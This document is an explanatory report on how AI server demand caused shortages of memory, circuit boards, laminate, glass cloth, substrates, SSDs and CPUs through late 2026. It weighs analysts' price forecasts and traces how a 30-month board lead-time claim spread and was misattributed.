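# How AI-driven shortages spread from memory to circuit boards, server SSDs and processors in late 2026

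## Which parts does an AI server need, and how did memory run short first?

An AI server is a computer for training or running large AI models, housed in a data center with thousands of others. A few large cloud companies, known as hyperscalers and including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, buy most of the world's supply. From the second half of 2025, their orders outpaced the production of computer memory. By the last quarter of 2026, ordinary memory cost roughly six times what it had in mid-2025, and PC makers were getting less of it than they ordered. In late October and November 2026, press reports described similar problems with other server parts: waits of up to 30 months for some circuit boards, a further 15–20% rise in the price of data-center storage drives, and processors that might become as scarce as AI chips had been.

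### Inside the server

Graphics processing units (GPUs) set an AI server apart from other servers. Running an AI model mostly means multiplying very large tables of numbers, and a GPU does thousands of multiplications at once. The CPU, the general-purpose processor in any computer, works through long and varied sequences of instructions. It runs the operating system and ordinary programs, and sends work to the GPUs. It also does much of the work for AI agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps using programs and other tools. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a system the size of a large cabinet, has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

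Both kinds of processor keep the data they are working on in DRAM, a fast memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. For CPUs, it usually comes on long sticks that plug into slots on the circuit board. The server version of the stick is called an RDIMM, and the current generation of chips on it is called DDR5. GPUs need data faster than these sticks can supply it, so memory makers also produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of thin DRAM chips with wiring running up through the layers. The stack sits beside the GPU in the same package. The industry calls all other DRAM conventional DRAM. The original design for Nvidia's coming Rubin Ultra chip used HBM stacks of 12 layers. By August 2026, Nvidia was also considering 8 layers, partly because DRAM was so short, according to *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) from the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce.

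AI servers keep data that must survive a power cut on SSDs, which are drives built from NAND flash chips. Flash is slower than DRAM but holds far more data for the same price. GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026) describes a demonstration by the flash maker Kioxia on an NVL72. The GPUs need their working data in fast memory, while the SSDs held a much larger collection of records for a GPU to search.

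Two kinds of board connect all these chips. The contacts on a bare processor are too small and too close together for an ordinary circuit board, so the processor sits on a chip substrate, a small board with very fine wiring that forms the base of its package. The package sits on the printed circuit board, a much larger board made of layers of copper wiring and glass-reinforced resin, which carries power and signals between packages. Board makers start with sheets of copper-clad laminate, which is resin, glass cloth and copper foil pressed together.

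### How the trade buys parts

Few of these parts are in stock, so buyers must wait between order and delivery, a period called the lead time. By early June 2026, lead times for circuit boards had passed 20 weeks, as Wang reported in *AI demand strains PCB supply chains, lead times stretch past 20 weeks* (2026), so a board ordered then would have arrived in late October at the earliest.

Memory is sold at contract, spot and retail prices. Large buyers negotiate contract prices with the maker, commonly for a quarter at a time. HBM makers have instead set prices once a year, so HBM prices lagged behind the quarterly increases in other DRAM, according to *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) from DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's memory-price service. The spot price is what a buyer pays on the open market for immediate delivery. In May 2026, spot buyers with urgent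 orders were raising their bids, according to Electronics Media's *Memory Spot Price Update*. Retail prices can move differently from both. That spring, TrendForce reported sharp falls in DDR5 kit prices in the United States, Europe and China while contract prices held, but PC Gamer looked at Amazon price histories for *TrendForce says DDR5 RAM kit prices have fallen sharply* and found it hard to see a downward trend there.

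A buyer who wants more certainty signs a long-term agreement, which reserves supply for a year or more, often with a price range or a prepayment. Some agreements signed since April 2026 cap the price. Large buyers now rely more on these agreements and less on the spot market, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026).

Memory reserved for one customer under the agreements is unavailable to others, and a maker that cannot fill every order rations its supply, which the trade calls allocation. In the spring of 2026, memory makers cut shipments to PC makers even though demand for PC memory was weakening, and the PC makers had to make up the shortfall at higher prices, as Tom's Hardware reported in *DRAM and NAND contract prices to climb again in Q2*. By September, memory makers were also tightening supply to the companies that assemble memory sticks for the retail market,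 according to Han (2026), in *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*.

### How memory ran short

GPUs had been scarce since the AI boom of 2023, and memory ran short next because of how its makers divide their capacity. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron produce most of the world's DRAM, and they choose how much of their capacity goes to HBM, server modules, or chips for PCs and phones. HBM used to sell for four to five times as much as server DDR5, according to TrendForce research in I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*, which made it attractive to produce. But HBM takes far more silicon wafers than conventional DRAM for the same amount of memory, as DRAMeXchange explained in late July 2026, so moving a wafer to HBM removes more ordinary memory than it adds in fast memory. TechInsights,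 a separate research firm, gave the same account in *The Ceiling Became the Floor* (2026).

Demand for ordinary memory then jumped as well. Cloud companies installed more AI servers than suppliers had expected and began stocking DDR5 for 2026 and 2027. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) of September 17 still forecast only "a slight undersupply" for 2026, though suppliers were already holding back their quotes. Eight weeks later, the *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) of November 12 described inventories as critically low and reported that makers were negotiating multi-year supply agreements. By then, server DDR5 had become so profitable that some makers were shifting capacity toward it, which gave HBM prices room to rise too. TrendForce put HBM and RDIMMs, both used in servers, at a combined 51% of all DRAM bits produced in 2026.

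TrendForce repeatedly raised its memory forecasts. It first expected contract prices of conventional DRAM to rise 8–13% in the fourth quarter of 2025 from the quarter before. It raised that forecast to 18–23% on October 29, in *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025), and to 45–50% by late November, according to SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025). For the first quarter of 2026, TrendForce raised its forecast from 55–60% to 90–95%, in *1Q26 Memory Price Outlook Sharply Upgraded as QoQ Increases Hit Record Highs* (2026). In late May, it raised its estimate of the 2026 memory market from $551.6 billion to $889.3 billion because of AI agents, in *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* (2026).

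Price rises were getting smaller by then. TrendForce forecast increases of 58–63% for the second quarter, reported in TweakTown's *DRAM prices to increase by up to 63% in Q2*, and 13–18% for the third, in DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026). Its forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026 was 10–15%, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). Compounding the midpoints of the five quarterly ranges puts conventional DRAM at about 5.9 times its third-quarter 2025 price by the end of 2026.

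That multiple combines a series of forecasts from a single firm, TrendForce, whose numbers SemiMedia, TweakTown and Evertiq repeated. It fits TrendForce's later figures for server DRAM alone, up 64% in the second half of 2025 and about 270% over 2026, which together imply a 6.1-fold increase. But in April 2026 TechInsights reported that some products had nearly doubled in price over a year, a much smaller rise than TrendForce's quarterly figures imply. TechInsights was tracking average selling prices, which may respond more slowly than new contract prices, but that explanation is a guess and probably doesn't account for the whole gap. Both firms reported rising prices, and TechInsights found them above the most extreme scenario it had modeled.

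Server DRAM was still scarce at the end of 2026, five quarters into the shortage, partly because CPUs had become easier to get, Evertiq reported. Cloud companies could build more general-purpose servers for AI agents, so they bought more RDIMMs for them. Output could not keep pace because components, wafer production, and packaging and testing capacity were all tight. Several new factories are due to start up in 2027, but DRAMeXchange expected no substantial output from them before 2028.

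### Memory's share of cloud spending

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), published on August 25, 2026, estimated that DRAM and flash together would take 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The full text, in DRAMeXchange's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), puts growth in that capital spending at 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027.

Together, these figures imply that spending on everything except memory, including processors, boards, buildings and power equipment, would fall by about 9% in 2027, in the middle of a construction boom. If capital spending in 2025 was 100, it would be 198 in 2026 and 297 in 2027. Memory would take 93 in 2026 and 202 in 2027, leaving 105 and then 95 for everything else. Other spending could fall if expensive memory crowds it out, and TrendForce did suggest that cloud companies could respond by putting less memory in each system.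 Still, a forecast that requires the rest of the budget to shrink is somewhat doubtful.

The 68% figure also predates a change in TrendForce's flash forecast. In August TrendForce expected memory contract prices to stay broadly high through 2027. On November 25 it forecast a glut of flash, with contract prices flat to 5% lower in the first quarter of 2027 and falling from the second, according to 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. The same day, TrendForce cut its forecast for 2027 DRAM revenue, though the new figure was still 69% above 2026. Both changes suggest a share below 68%. How far below depends mostly on DRAM and HBM, which TrendForce still expected to be in short supply all year.

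### When DRAM might get cheaper

In the base case TrendForce gave on November 27, price increases shrink through 2027, prices may go flat in the second half of that year, and contract prices for all DRAM products first fall in the first quarter of 2028. In its bear case, server makers cut their purchases more sharply and companies along the supply chain run down their stocks, so conventional DRAM prices start falling in the fourth quarter of 2027. The Japanese phone-news site すまほん!! explains the reasoning at length in *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026), and GeekRadar reported the same dates.

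At an event in Seoul on November 18, TrendForce forecast that DRAM prices would rise by 5–10%, 3–8%, 0–5% and 0–5% in the four quarters of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Compounded, even these slower increases would make DRAM 8% to 31% more expensive at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026.

Since the summer, buyers had become unsure how the US midterm elections would affect data-center construction, whether Nvidia would keep helping to finance smaller AI cloud firms, and how far new US export rules would limit computing in Asia. Some Chinese cloud companies had already cut the amount of server DRAM they planned to buy for 2027 outside their long-term agreements. North American companies promptly bought that memory, so total demand hardly changed. These cuts are not enough for the base case, which requires growth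 in server shipments to slow in 2028 while DRAM output keeps growing strongly.

TrendForce's forecast for a single quarter moved by more than 30 percentage points within weeks in late 2025, so its estimate of a turning point a year or more away can only be rough. Other analysts expect the turn at about the same time. Three days before it summarized the outlook in *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026), 第一财经 reported that Goldman Sachs thought 2027 might be the tightest year for DRAM in fifteen years and advised caution about 2028. Jeff Pu of GF Securities expected the price to halve in 2028 from a peak of $16 per gigabyte, according to TechRadar's *Memory prices could start to fall in 2028*. On TrendForce's figures, a halving would still leave conventional DRAM at more than three times its mid-2025 price. The memory makers say the shortage will last years longer, as Morales noted in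 *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (2026), but they are also asking customers to sign long agreements.

### When the other parts ran short

The other shortages were months old by November 2026. DIGITIMES, the Taiwanese trade paper that published Wang's article on circuit boards, had run headlines about a fight for laminate as early as October 2025. By July 2026 server CPUs were also running short. *Server CPUs are AI boom's next scarce commodity* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that Chinese cloud and internet companies were coming under pressure to commit to long-term supply of the once-plentiful part. The late-autumn reports covered these shortages together and added more alarming numbers. Each shortage below was visible by the date given, and trade buyers may well have felt it sooner.

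| Date | Part | What the trade press or analysts reported |
|---|---|---|
| September 17, 2025 | Server DRAM | Suppliers delay quotes as cloud companies buy ahead (TrendForce) |
| October 22, 2025 | Copper-clad laminate | AI server boards set off a fight for material (DIGITIMES) |
| January 20, 2026 | Glass cloth | Laminate makers stop accepting changes to orders (DIGITIMES) |
| March 27, 2026 | Copper-clad laminate | Lead times reach six months, and makers impose quotas (DIGITIMES) |
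| Spring 2026 | Flash, including server SSDs | TrendForce expects a pronounced shortage through 2026 (Tom's Hardware) |
| June 5, 2026 | Printed circuit boards | Lead times pass 20 weeks (Wang) |
| July 23, 2026 | Server CPUs | Chinese buyers face pressure to sign long-term commitments (Hsiao) |
| Late October and November 2026 | Boards, server SSDs and CPUs together | Reports of 30-month waits, further SSD price rises and a GPU-like squeeze on CPUs |

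## Where did the 30-month figure for circuit boards come from?

The figure came from a single circuit-board maker, which the newspaper Nikkei Asia quoted anonymously in late October 2026. The maker said lead times had doubled for a significant number of its products and some orders were taking up to 30 months. A second unnamed maker told Nikkei it would not fill a new order until late 2028. Four articles repeated the 30-month figure over the next four weeks, but none cited another maker with waits that long. Most circuit-board buyers were probably waiting months rather than years.

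### How the number spread

Tom's Hardware's *AI demand triggers massive PCB shortage for PC makers* appeared on October 29 and credited Nikkei. Its headline read "lead times stretch to 30 months", without mentioning that this applied only to some orders. HardverFokusz.hu's Hungarian article *Válság a nyomtatott áramkörök piacán az AI miatt* (2026) retold the story on November 2 and kept that limit. However, it gave late 2028 as the delivery date for any order placed in November, though Nikkei got that date from one company.

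The fullest retelling, TechRadar's *First RAM, now circuit boards*, followed on November 12. It was third-hand, drawing on a summary of Nikkei's report by another hardware site, Guru3D. It was also the most careful of the four, distinguishing between the two makers and warning that the 30 months applied to some orders at one supplier and was not an industry average. It added that the chairman of Unimicron, a large Taiwanese board maker, had used the same number a week before Nikkei's report, for deliveries of production equipment. Late equipment delays new production lines, but it is weak evidence of how long customers wait for boards from existing ones, so the two 30-month figures don't confirm each other.

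The last step was a misattribution. On November 18, the Global Electronics Association, an industry trade body, issued an alert titled *Growing Shortages Across the PCB Supply Chain Threaten the Next Wave* (2026). The next day, Evertiq's *PCB shortage could rival 2021 chip crisis, industry association warns* (2026) gave the alert's lead time for high-layer boards, the complicated kind that AI servers need, as 16–20 weeks or more. It did not mention 30 months. On November 22, Hart's *AI Server Demand Stretches PCB Lead Times to 30 Months* (2026) repeated the 16–20 weeks but credited the 30-month figure to the Association. The article also said some orders would have to wait until late 2028, the date Nikkei had from its second maker, so Hart probably combined Nikkei's story with the alert.

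That mistake makes the number look much better supported than it is, because a trade body collects figures from many companies and Nikkei's figure came from one company's remark. Thirty months is about 130 weeks, more than six times the upper end of the Association's range.

### What the maker's remark can mean

Because Nikkei's source is anonymous, outsiders can't check which boards it makes, who ordered them or how many orders were affected. "Up to" gives only the longest wait, so the source could truthfully have said it whether three orders in a thousand faced that wait or five hundred did.

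The maker also said that many lead times had doubled, which suggests that the 30-month orders were unusual even for it. Jabil, a contract manufacturer that buys boards for many electronics brands, put ordinary lead times at 5 to 8 weeks in a procurement guide covering the second quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. Doubling that gives 10 to 16 weeks. If the maker was comparing with mid-2026, when the trade press was already reporting 20 weeks, doubling gives 40 weeks. A doubled lead time would reach 30 months only if the same boards had previously taken 15 months, far longer than any wait reported before the squeeze.

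The second maker's date implies a wait of about 24 to 26 months, because an order placed in late October 2026 would be filled between October and December 2028. A 30-month wait would run to about April 2029. TechRadar treated the two claims as different ends of a range, which is reasonable, since the companies may make different boards for different customers. But the shorter wait may be more worrying. The first maker was describing some of its orders, while the second, as TechRadar reported it, was describing any order placed that day.

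A separate report from the summer makes such waits more believable. In Evertiq's *AI data centres are consuming PCBs* (2026), published on July 28, Didrik Bech of the board supplier Confidee described a notice from one of China's largest makers of boards for AI. The maker had told customers that it could not deliver anything ordered after July 10 until 2028. A customer who ordered a day late therefore faced a minimum wait of almost 18 months. Bech was passing on news he had received only hours earlier, and Evertiq's headline, "Chinese lead times stretch to 2028", generalized from one company to the whole country. Still, the report came three months before Nikkei's and through a different channel. It is weaker as supporting evidence because the Chinese maker may be one of Nikkei's two companies.

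A fixed cut-off date also suggests that the wait came from a backlog of orders. No board takes 18 months to build, so the Chinese maker had probably promised its 2027 output to customers who ordered earlier, leaving new customers to wait.

### Waits for boards and waits for materials

The only person Nikkei named on board lead times was Natarajan Ramachandran, a director at the chip company Broadcom. In April 2026 he said lead times had gone from six weeks to six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *PC makers report surging prices across different components*. As a buyer, he had nothing to gain by making board suppliers look busy. He didn't specify the type of board, but Broadcom sells networking and AI chips for data centers, so it probably needs complicated ones.

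Delays in getting laminate could account for most of that increase. On March 12, Evertiq's *PCB lead times extend as material shortages and AI demand strain supply* (2026) cited figures from the German board maker ILFA. The wait for FR-4, the glass-and-epoxy laminate in most ordinary boards, had grown from a few days to around four weeks. The wait for advanced laminates, which tolerate more heat and carry fast signals better, had reached up to 140 days, or 20 weeks. If a board maker orders advanced laminate only once it has a customer's order, and then needs the usual 5 to 8 weeks, the customer waits 25 to 28 weeks, or about six months, as Ramachandran said. The same calculation for an ordinary board gives 9 to 12 weeks. Makers with laminate in stock could deliver sooner.

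ILFA's numbers are weaker confirmation than they seem. Eight days earlier, *Global shortage of glass fiber cloth continues*, by Confidee's chief operating officer (Goh, 2026), had given nearly identical ones: from 3 days to about 4 weeks for FR-4, and up to 140 days for advanced materials. ILFA and Confidee may both have been repeating what the same laminate suppliers told them.

Some of the apparent disagreement between reports comes from comparing laminate with finished boards. For example, TechRadar listed ILFA's four weeks alongside Ramachandran's six months. Wang's June figure of 20 weeks may also mix the two, since the headline refers to the whole board supply chain and 20 weeks equals the 140 days quoted for advanced laminate in March.

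| Date | Who gave the figure | What it covers | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 to early 2026 | Jabil | Boards in general | 5–8 weeks |
| March 4, 2026 | Confidee (Goh) | Laminate: standard FR-4; advanced | About 4 weeks, from 3 days; up to 20 weeks |
| March 12, 2026 | ILFA (Evertiq) | Laminate: standard FR-4; advanced | About 4 weeks, from a few days; up to 20 weeks |
| April 2026 | Broadcom director, to Nikkei (Tom's Hardware) | Boards, type not given | Six months, from six weeks |
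| June 5, 2026 | DIGITIMES (Wang) | Board supply chain, product not given | More than 20 weeks |
| July 28, 2026 | One Chinese maker, through Bech (Evertiq) | Orders placed after July 10 with a maker specializing in AI boards | At least 18 months or so |
| Late October 2026 | First unnamed maker, to Nikkei (TechRadar) | Many of its products, type not given | Doubled, starting point not given |
| Late October 2026 | First unnamed maker, to Nikkei (TechRadar) | Some of its orders, type not given | Up to 30 months |
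| Late October 2026 | Second unnamed maker, to Nikkei (TechRadar) | New orders, type not given | About 24–26 months |
| November 18, 2026 | Global Electronics Association (Evertiq) | High-layer boards | 16–20 weeks or more |

The Association's figure for November is shorter than Ramachandran's for April, but this is weak evidence that waits had shortened, because the Association gave no upper limit for its range and Broadcom is only one buyer.

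### Orders through 2030

Nikkei also reported that a leading laminate supplier had orders running through 2030, which the Tom's Hardware headline turned into "order books full until 2030". An order book lists what customers have agreed to buy, often in instalments, so a book that is full until 2030 doesn't necessarily mean a four-year wait. A customer who orders monthly deliveries from 2026 until 2030 may get the first one within weeks. In October 2026, DIGITIMES reported from a trade show in Taipei that AI customers were seeking three-year partnerships. A board maker that signed one that month would have had orders until October 2029 even if it delivered every board on time.

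The laminate supplier also planned to triple its capacity by 2028, so the wait for new customers depends on whether existing orders fill only its present capacity or the added capacity too. Suppose it makes 100 units a year and has orders for 400, which would take four years at the present rate. If it made 100 units in 2027 and 300 in 2028, it would finish by the end of 2028, two years sooner. If customers have reserved the added output as well, a new customer could wait until 2030 or later. TechRadar wrote that the orders ran that far despite the expansion, which suggests that the added output is also reserved, but the supplier is unnamed, so its order book is hard to check.

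Buyers may also cancel some of the orders. Those who expect rationing tend to order more than they need or place the same order with several suppliers, a practice known as double ordering. If three makers each hold an order for the same boards, the customer will eventually cancel two, and the queue will shorten even if no new factory opens. The Association advised manufacturers against the practice and acknowledged that demand could fall in 2027. TechRadar noted that suppliers have little reason to correct an impression of scarcity.

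The 30-month orders could also include advance reservations. If a server company books boards now for a machine due in 2029, the order takes 30 months even though nothing is delayed. The maker in Nikkei's report was talking about lead times getting longer, so a real delay is more likely, but the retellings of that report don't rule out reservations.

### How long a typical buyer waited

For high-layer boards, the Association's figure of 16–20 weeks or more is the best starting point. In its alert, the Association was urging governments to subsidize board production, so it had no reason to pick a low number. If 30 months had been common among its members, it would surely have led with that figure.

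North American order data allow a rough check. Bookings rose 56.1% in the first nine months of 2026 and shipments only 13.3%, according to Association figures that Evertiq and Hart both reported. If bookings and shipments were equal in the same months of 2025, bookings in 2026 exceeded shipments by about 38%. Over nine months, that would add 3.4 months of work, or about 15 weeks, to the makers' backlog. Adding Jabil's normal 5 to 8 weeks gives a wait of 20 to 23 weeks for a new order, close to the Association's range.

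The backlog was still growing in the autumn. The Global Electronics Association's *North American PCB Orders Surge as September Shipments Fall 6.4%* (2026) put the book-to-bill ratio, the value of new orders divided by the value of shipments, at 1.77. At that ratio, makers add about three weeks of work to their backlog every month. A five-month backlog would still take more than two and a half years to reach 30 months.

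This check has weaknesses. The figures are in dollars, so higher prices on new orders inflate the backlog. Double ordering inflates it too. Bookings and shipments may not have been equal in 2025. More than 90% of the world's boards come from Asia, where the makers with the longest reported waits probably are.

The reports suggest that a typical buyer ordering high-layer boards in November 2026 waited about four to six months. The wait for simple boards was probably two to four months, but that estimate is less certain because it is based on laminate waits from March, and standard laminate became scarcer over the summer. New customers of the busiest AI board makers could wait 18 months or more, and a few perhaps 30. Any of these ranges could be off by a month or two. A typical wait of a year or more is much less likely, since it would contradict Ramachandran, the Association and the order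 data.

Average lead times also leave out the orders that makers refuse. The market research firm in4ma reported in July that some makers had told existing customers they would stop producing standard boards, according to TechRadar. Those customers had to find a new supplier before they could place an order.

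## Why can't board makers quickly make more?

Board makers are producing more, but orders have grown much faster. Taiwan's makers produced NT$245.6 billion ($7.8 billion) of boards in the first quarter of 2026, up 19.6% from a year earlier, according to Wang's *AI server demand drives Taiwan PCB output toward NT$256.1B in 2Q26* (2026). WNIE's *AI Reshapes the Industry Landscape* reported that the Taiwan Printed Circuit Association (TPCA) expected world output to grow 13.9% in 2026, to $105.2 billion. Both figures are sales values, so some of the growth comes from higher prices. Faster growth is hard because AI server boards use several times as much material and machine time as ordinary ones. The best materials come from very few suppliers, and some new machines take more than two years to arrive.

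### From laminate to finished board

The maker of a multilayer board works in this order:

1. The maker starts with thin sheets of copper-clad laminate that have copper on both sides. It coats the copper with a light-sensitive film, exposes the wiring pattern and washes the film off wherever there should be no wire. A chemical bath then etches away the bare copper, leaving two layers of wiring on each sheet.
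2. Cameras check every sheet for breaks and short circuits, because nobody can repair an inner layer later.
3. Workers stack the sheets with glass cloth and half-cured resin between them, and copper foil on the top and bottom. A press heats and squeezes the stack for a few hours until the resin has melted and hardened.
4. Machines drill thousands of holes through the stack.
5. Chemical baths and an electric current coat the walls of the holes with copper, so that each hole connects wiring on different layers.
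6. The maker etches the two outer layers, adds a protective coating and tests every connection electrically.

A 12-layer board made this way has five inner sheets and a 48-layer board has 23, so the 48-layer board needs more than four times as much etching and inspection. It also takes longer to drill, because a machine can drill several thin boards stacked together but may have to drill thick ones one at a time. Plating is slow too, because fresh solution hardly reaches the middle of a deep, narrow hole. Many AI boards also have holes that connect only some of the layers. To make those, the maker presses, drills and plates some of the layers, then adds more and repeats the steps.

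Boards that carry fast signals also need a second round of drilling, because the unused end of a plated hole reflects part of the signal back along the wire. The maker drills that end out from the other side of the board.

More layers also mean more scrap, because a fault in any one layer ruins the whole board. Each sheet stretches or shrinks slightly in the press, yet the drill has to hit a tiny copper pad on every one.

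### How many boards the same material makes

The German board maker Würth Elektronik estimates that AI server boards have three to five times as many layers as conventional ones, according to TechRadar. The Global Electronics Association's November 18 alert similarly lists around 12 layers for a typical board and 40–60 or more for AI servers. Some boards for high-end GPUs have as many as 90 layers, Hart wrote.

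Suppose a factory gets enough laminate each month for 100 boards of 12 layers, and 95 of them pass the final test. If all boards are the same size and every layer is equally likely to have a fatal fault, independently of the others, the yield falls from 95% for 12 layers to 0.95³, or 86%, for 36 layers and 0.95⁵, or 77%, for 60 layers.

| Layers per board | Boards started | Yield | Good boards | Material per good board |
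|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100 | 95% | 95 | 1× |
| 36 | 33 | 86% | 29 | 3.3× |
| 60 | 20 | 77% | 15 | 6.1× |

The factory ships 70% to 84% fewer boards from the same laminate. Most of that drop comes from the extra layers, and scrap adds a little. Real yields at 60 layers are probably lower than the example assumes, since thick boards are also harder to drill and plate. At a yield of 60%, the factory would ship 12 boards.

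If machines rather than laminate limit production, output depends on the slowest step. A drill that handles three thin boards at once but only one thick one produces a third as many thick boards per hour, before counting scrap. Cori Masters, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said in November that boards with many layers take longer to pass through a factory and reduce the use of its lines for traditional products, according to Hart.

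Hart also wrote, without giving a source, that an AI server can use 10 to 15 times as much board material as a conventional server. The figure probably didn't come from the Association, because neither Evertiq's account of the alert nor the Chinese wire report in 凤凰网's *美国行业协会预警* (2026) includes it.

Hart's claim is compatible with Würth's estimate, because Hart's covers all the material in one server and Würth's covers the layers in one board. If each good board takes 3.3 to 6.1 times as much material, an AI server would need roughly 1.6 to 4.5 times as much board area to use 10 to 15 times as much material overall. That increase in area is believable, because an AI server has boards for GPUs and for the network between them as well as the usual main board.

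T.J. Tseng, then chairman of the board and substrate maker Unimicron, had already given a far larger figure in late 2025. He said AI servers need 50 to 60 times the board volume of traditional ones, according to TVBS (2026). By the same arithmetic, that takes 8 to 18 times the board area, which seems too much for a single machine. The figure would make sense if Tseng was comparing a whole cabinet with one ordinary server, since Nvidia's NVL72 cabinet has as many CPUs as 18 two-processor servers.

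### Copper foil, resin and laminate

The Association sees glass fiber, resin, copper foil and production equipment as the main constraints on board supply. According to industry estimates in its alert, at least $10 billion has gone into new board plants in Southeast Asia over the past three years, and at least as much into plants in China. But the new production lines need the same scarce materials as the old ones.

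Foil makers deposit copper from a solution onto a turning metal drum and peel it off as a thin sheet. Fast signals travel close to the copper's surface, so a rough surface weakens them. But roughness helps the foil grip the resin, so it is harder to make foil that is very smooth and still sticks. The resin also absorbs some of each signal's energy, though low-loss resins absorb less.

The industry grades laminates for fast signals as M7, M8, M9 and so on, after Panasonic's Megtron products, and a higher number means less signal loss. In early 2026 M8 was the mainstream grade for AI equipment, and M9 was due to enter volume production in the second half of the year, according to the technology site t.media. By October exhibitors at the TPCA Show, the industry's annual trade fair in Taipei, were already moving toward M10, according to 三立新聞網's *2026電路板大展 法人精選台廠最強5檔* (2026). Each new grade needs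 new materials, which customers have to test before they will buy.

The Taiwanese company Elite Material was the first to qualify for M9. Its revenue in January and February 2026 was 50% higher than a year earlier, and laminate lead times had reached 24 weeks, t.media wrote. Hart put the lead time for low-loss laminates in November at 14 to 18 weeks and says waits had risen sharply over the year. Hart's lower figure may reflect a different grade of laminate rather than a shorter wait.

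Ordinary laminate is getting more expensive too. 三立新聞網 expected prices for low and middle grades to keep rising into the first half of 2027, because raw materials were in short supply and lead times were getting longer.

### Glass cloth for boards and for chips

Glass cloth gives laminate its strength. Manufacturers make the cloth by melting glass, drawing it through tiny holes into threads finer than a hair, and weaving the threads. AI hardware needs two special kinds. Circuit boards mainly need low-Dk cloth, which slows signals less than ordinary glass does. Chip substrates need low-expansion cloth, which hardly grows when it warms up. The best-known low-expansion cloth is T-glass from the Japanese company Nittobo. Nittobo has about 90% of the T-glass market, according to TrendForce's *2026 T-Glass Supply Shortages* (2026).

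Substrates need T-glass because silicon expands very little when heated, by about 3 millionths of its length per °C, while ordinary board material expands by about 15 millionths. If a 50 mm wide piece of silicon and an ordinary board under it cooled by 200°C after soldering, the board would shrink 0.12 mm more than the silicon, about the distance between two neighboring contacts. The package would bend, or the solder joints would crack. T-glass expands roughly half as much as ordinary glass, so a core made with it stays flatter.

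The mismatch grows with the width of the chip, and AI chips keep getting wider. The substrate for Nvidia's Rubin measures 100 by 91 mm and has 18 to 20 layers. Rubin takes 71% more substrate area than Blackwell, the previous generation, according to *ABF 載板 2027-28 供不應求缺口擴大* (2026) by the Taiwanese broker KGI. Rubin systems also replace some cables with large circuit boards, which adds to the demand for high-end cloth, TrendForce noted.

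Nittobo and Taiwan Glass, the two largest suppliers of high-end cloth, were both short of capacity by June 2026. Low-expansion cloth and second-generation low-Dk cloth were the scarcest. In *High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027*, Wang (2026) expected these shortages to last through 2027. Since the same companies make cloth for boards and for substrates, a plant they build for one may add little supply for the other.

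New suppliers can't replace Nittobo quickly because new capacity takes time to reach full output and customers must test a new supplier's cloth before they use it, according to a TPCA account on I-Connect007. Substrates also take longer to make as they gain layers and finer wiring. Substrate makers such as Taiwan's Kinsus were looking for alternatives in October, according to 三立新聞網's *南亞追上日東紡？* (2026). Cores made of solid glass or ceramic could remove the need for the cloth, but makers don't expect to start mass-producing them until 2029.

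Substrates depend on a second near-monopoly. The thin insulating film between their outer wiring layers is called ABF, for Ajinomoto Build-up Film, and Hart puts Ajinomoto's share of the world supply above 95%. Forecasts of how far substrates and their materials will fall short of demand in 2027 vary by a factor of two:

| Forecast | What it covers | Shortfall in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| KGI, July 2026 | ABF substrates | 22%, then 29% in 2028 |
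| Unimicron's chairman, October 2026 (TechRadar) | Low-expansion cloth, laminate and ABF | About 20% |
| TPCA Show coverage, October 2026 (三立新聞網) | T-glass | 20–30% |
| DIGITIMES, December 2026 | High-end ABF substrates only | Up to 40% |

The highest estimate comes from DIGITIMES's *關鍵材料短缺且設備交期拉長 高階ABF載板2027年缺口恐達4成* (2026), which forecast demand of 213,600 square meters for high-end substrates. It doesn't contradict the other estimates, because it excludes simpler substrates, which take less of every input to make.

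KGI's estimate of a 29% shortage in 2028 roughly matches its growth forecasts. The broker expected demand, measured by area, to grow 39% a year from 2025 to 2028, to 2.7 times its 2025 level, and capacity to grow 86% over the same three years. If supply and demand were equal in 2025, capacity would be 31% short in 2028. But the result depends heavily on the growth in demand, and KGI was recommending shares in Zhen Ding, the maker with the largest expansion plan in its report.

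An October DIGITIMES headline probably gave the wrong number when it had Unimicron's chairman expecting substrates to reach 14 times their current size by 2030. A substrate with 14 times the area of Rubin's would be about 36 cm on each side. In KGI's report, the 14 refers to the area of silicon in a package. By 2028, the chipmaker TSMC plans packages whose silicon covers 14 times the area that a chip-printing machine can expose at once, up from 3.3 times in an earlier generation. The headline may have mixed up the two measures.

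### Waiting for machines

S.C. Chien, who succeeded Tseng as Unimicron's chairman, gave the keynote at the opening of the TPCA Show on October 20, 2026 (Wang, 2026, *AI customers seek 3-year partnerships*). He said lead times for some key production equipment had reached 30 months, according to TechRadar. More than 80% of equipment was taking longer than usual, and for over a fifth the wait had more than doubled. In the same speech, he forecast a 20% shortfall in key materials.

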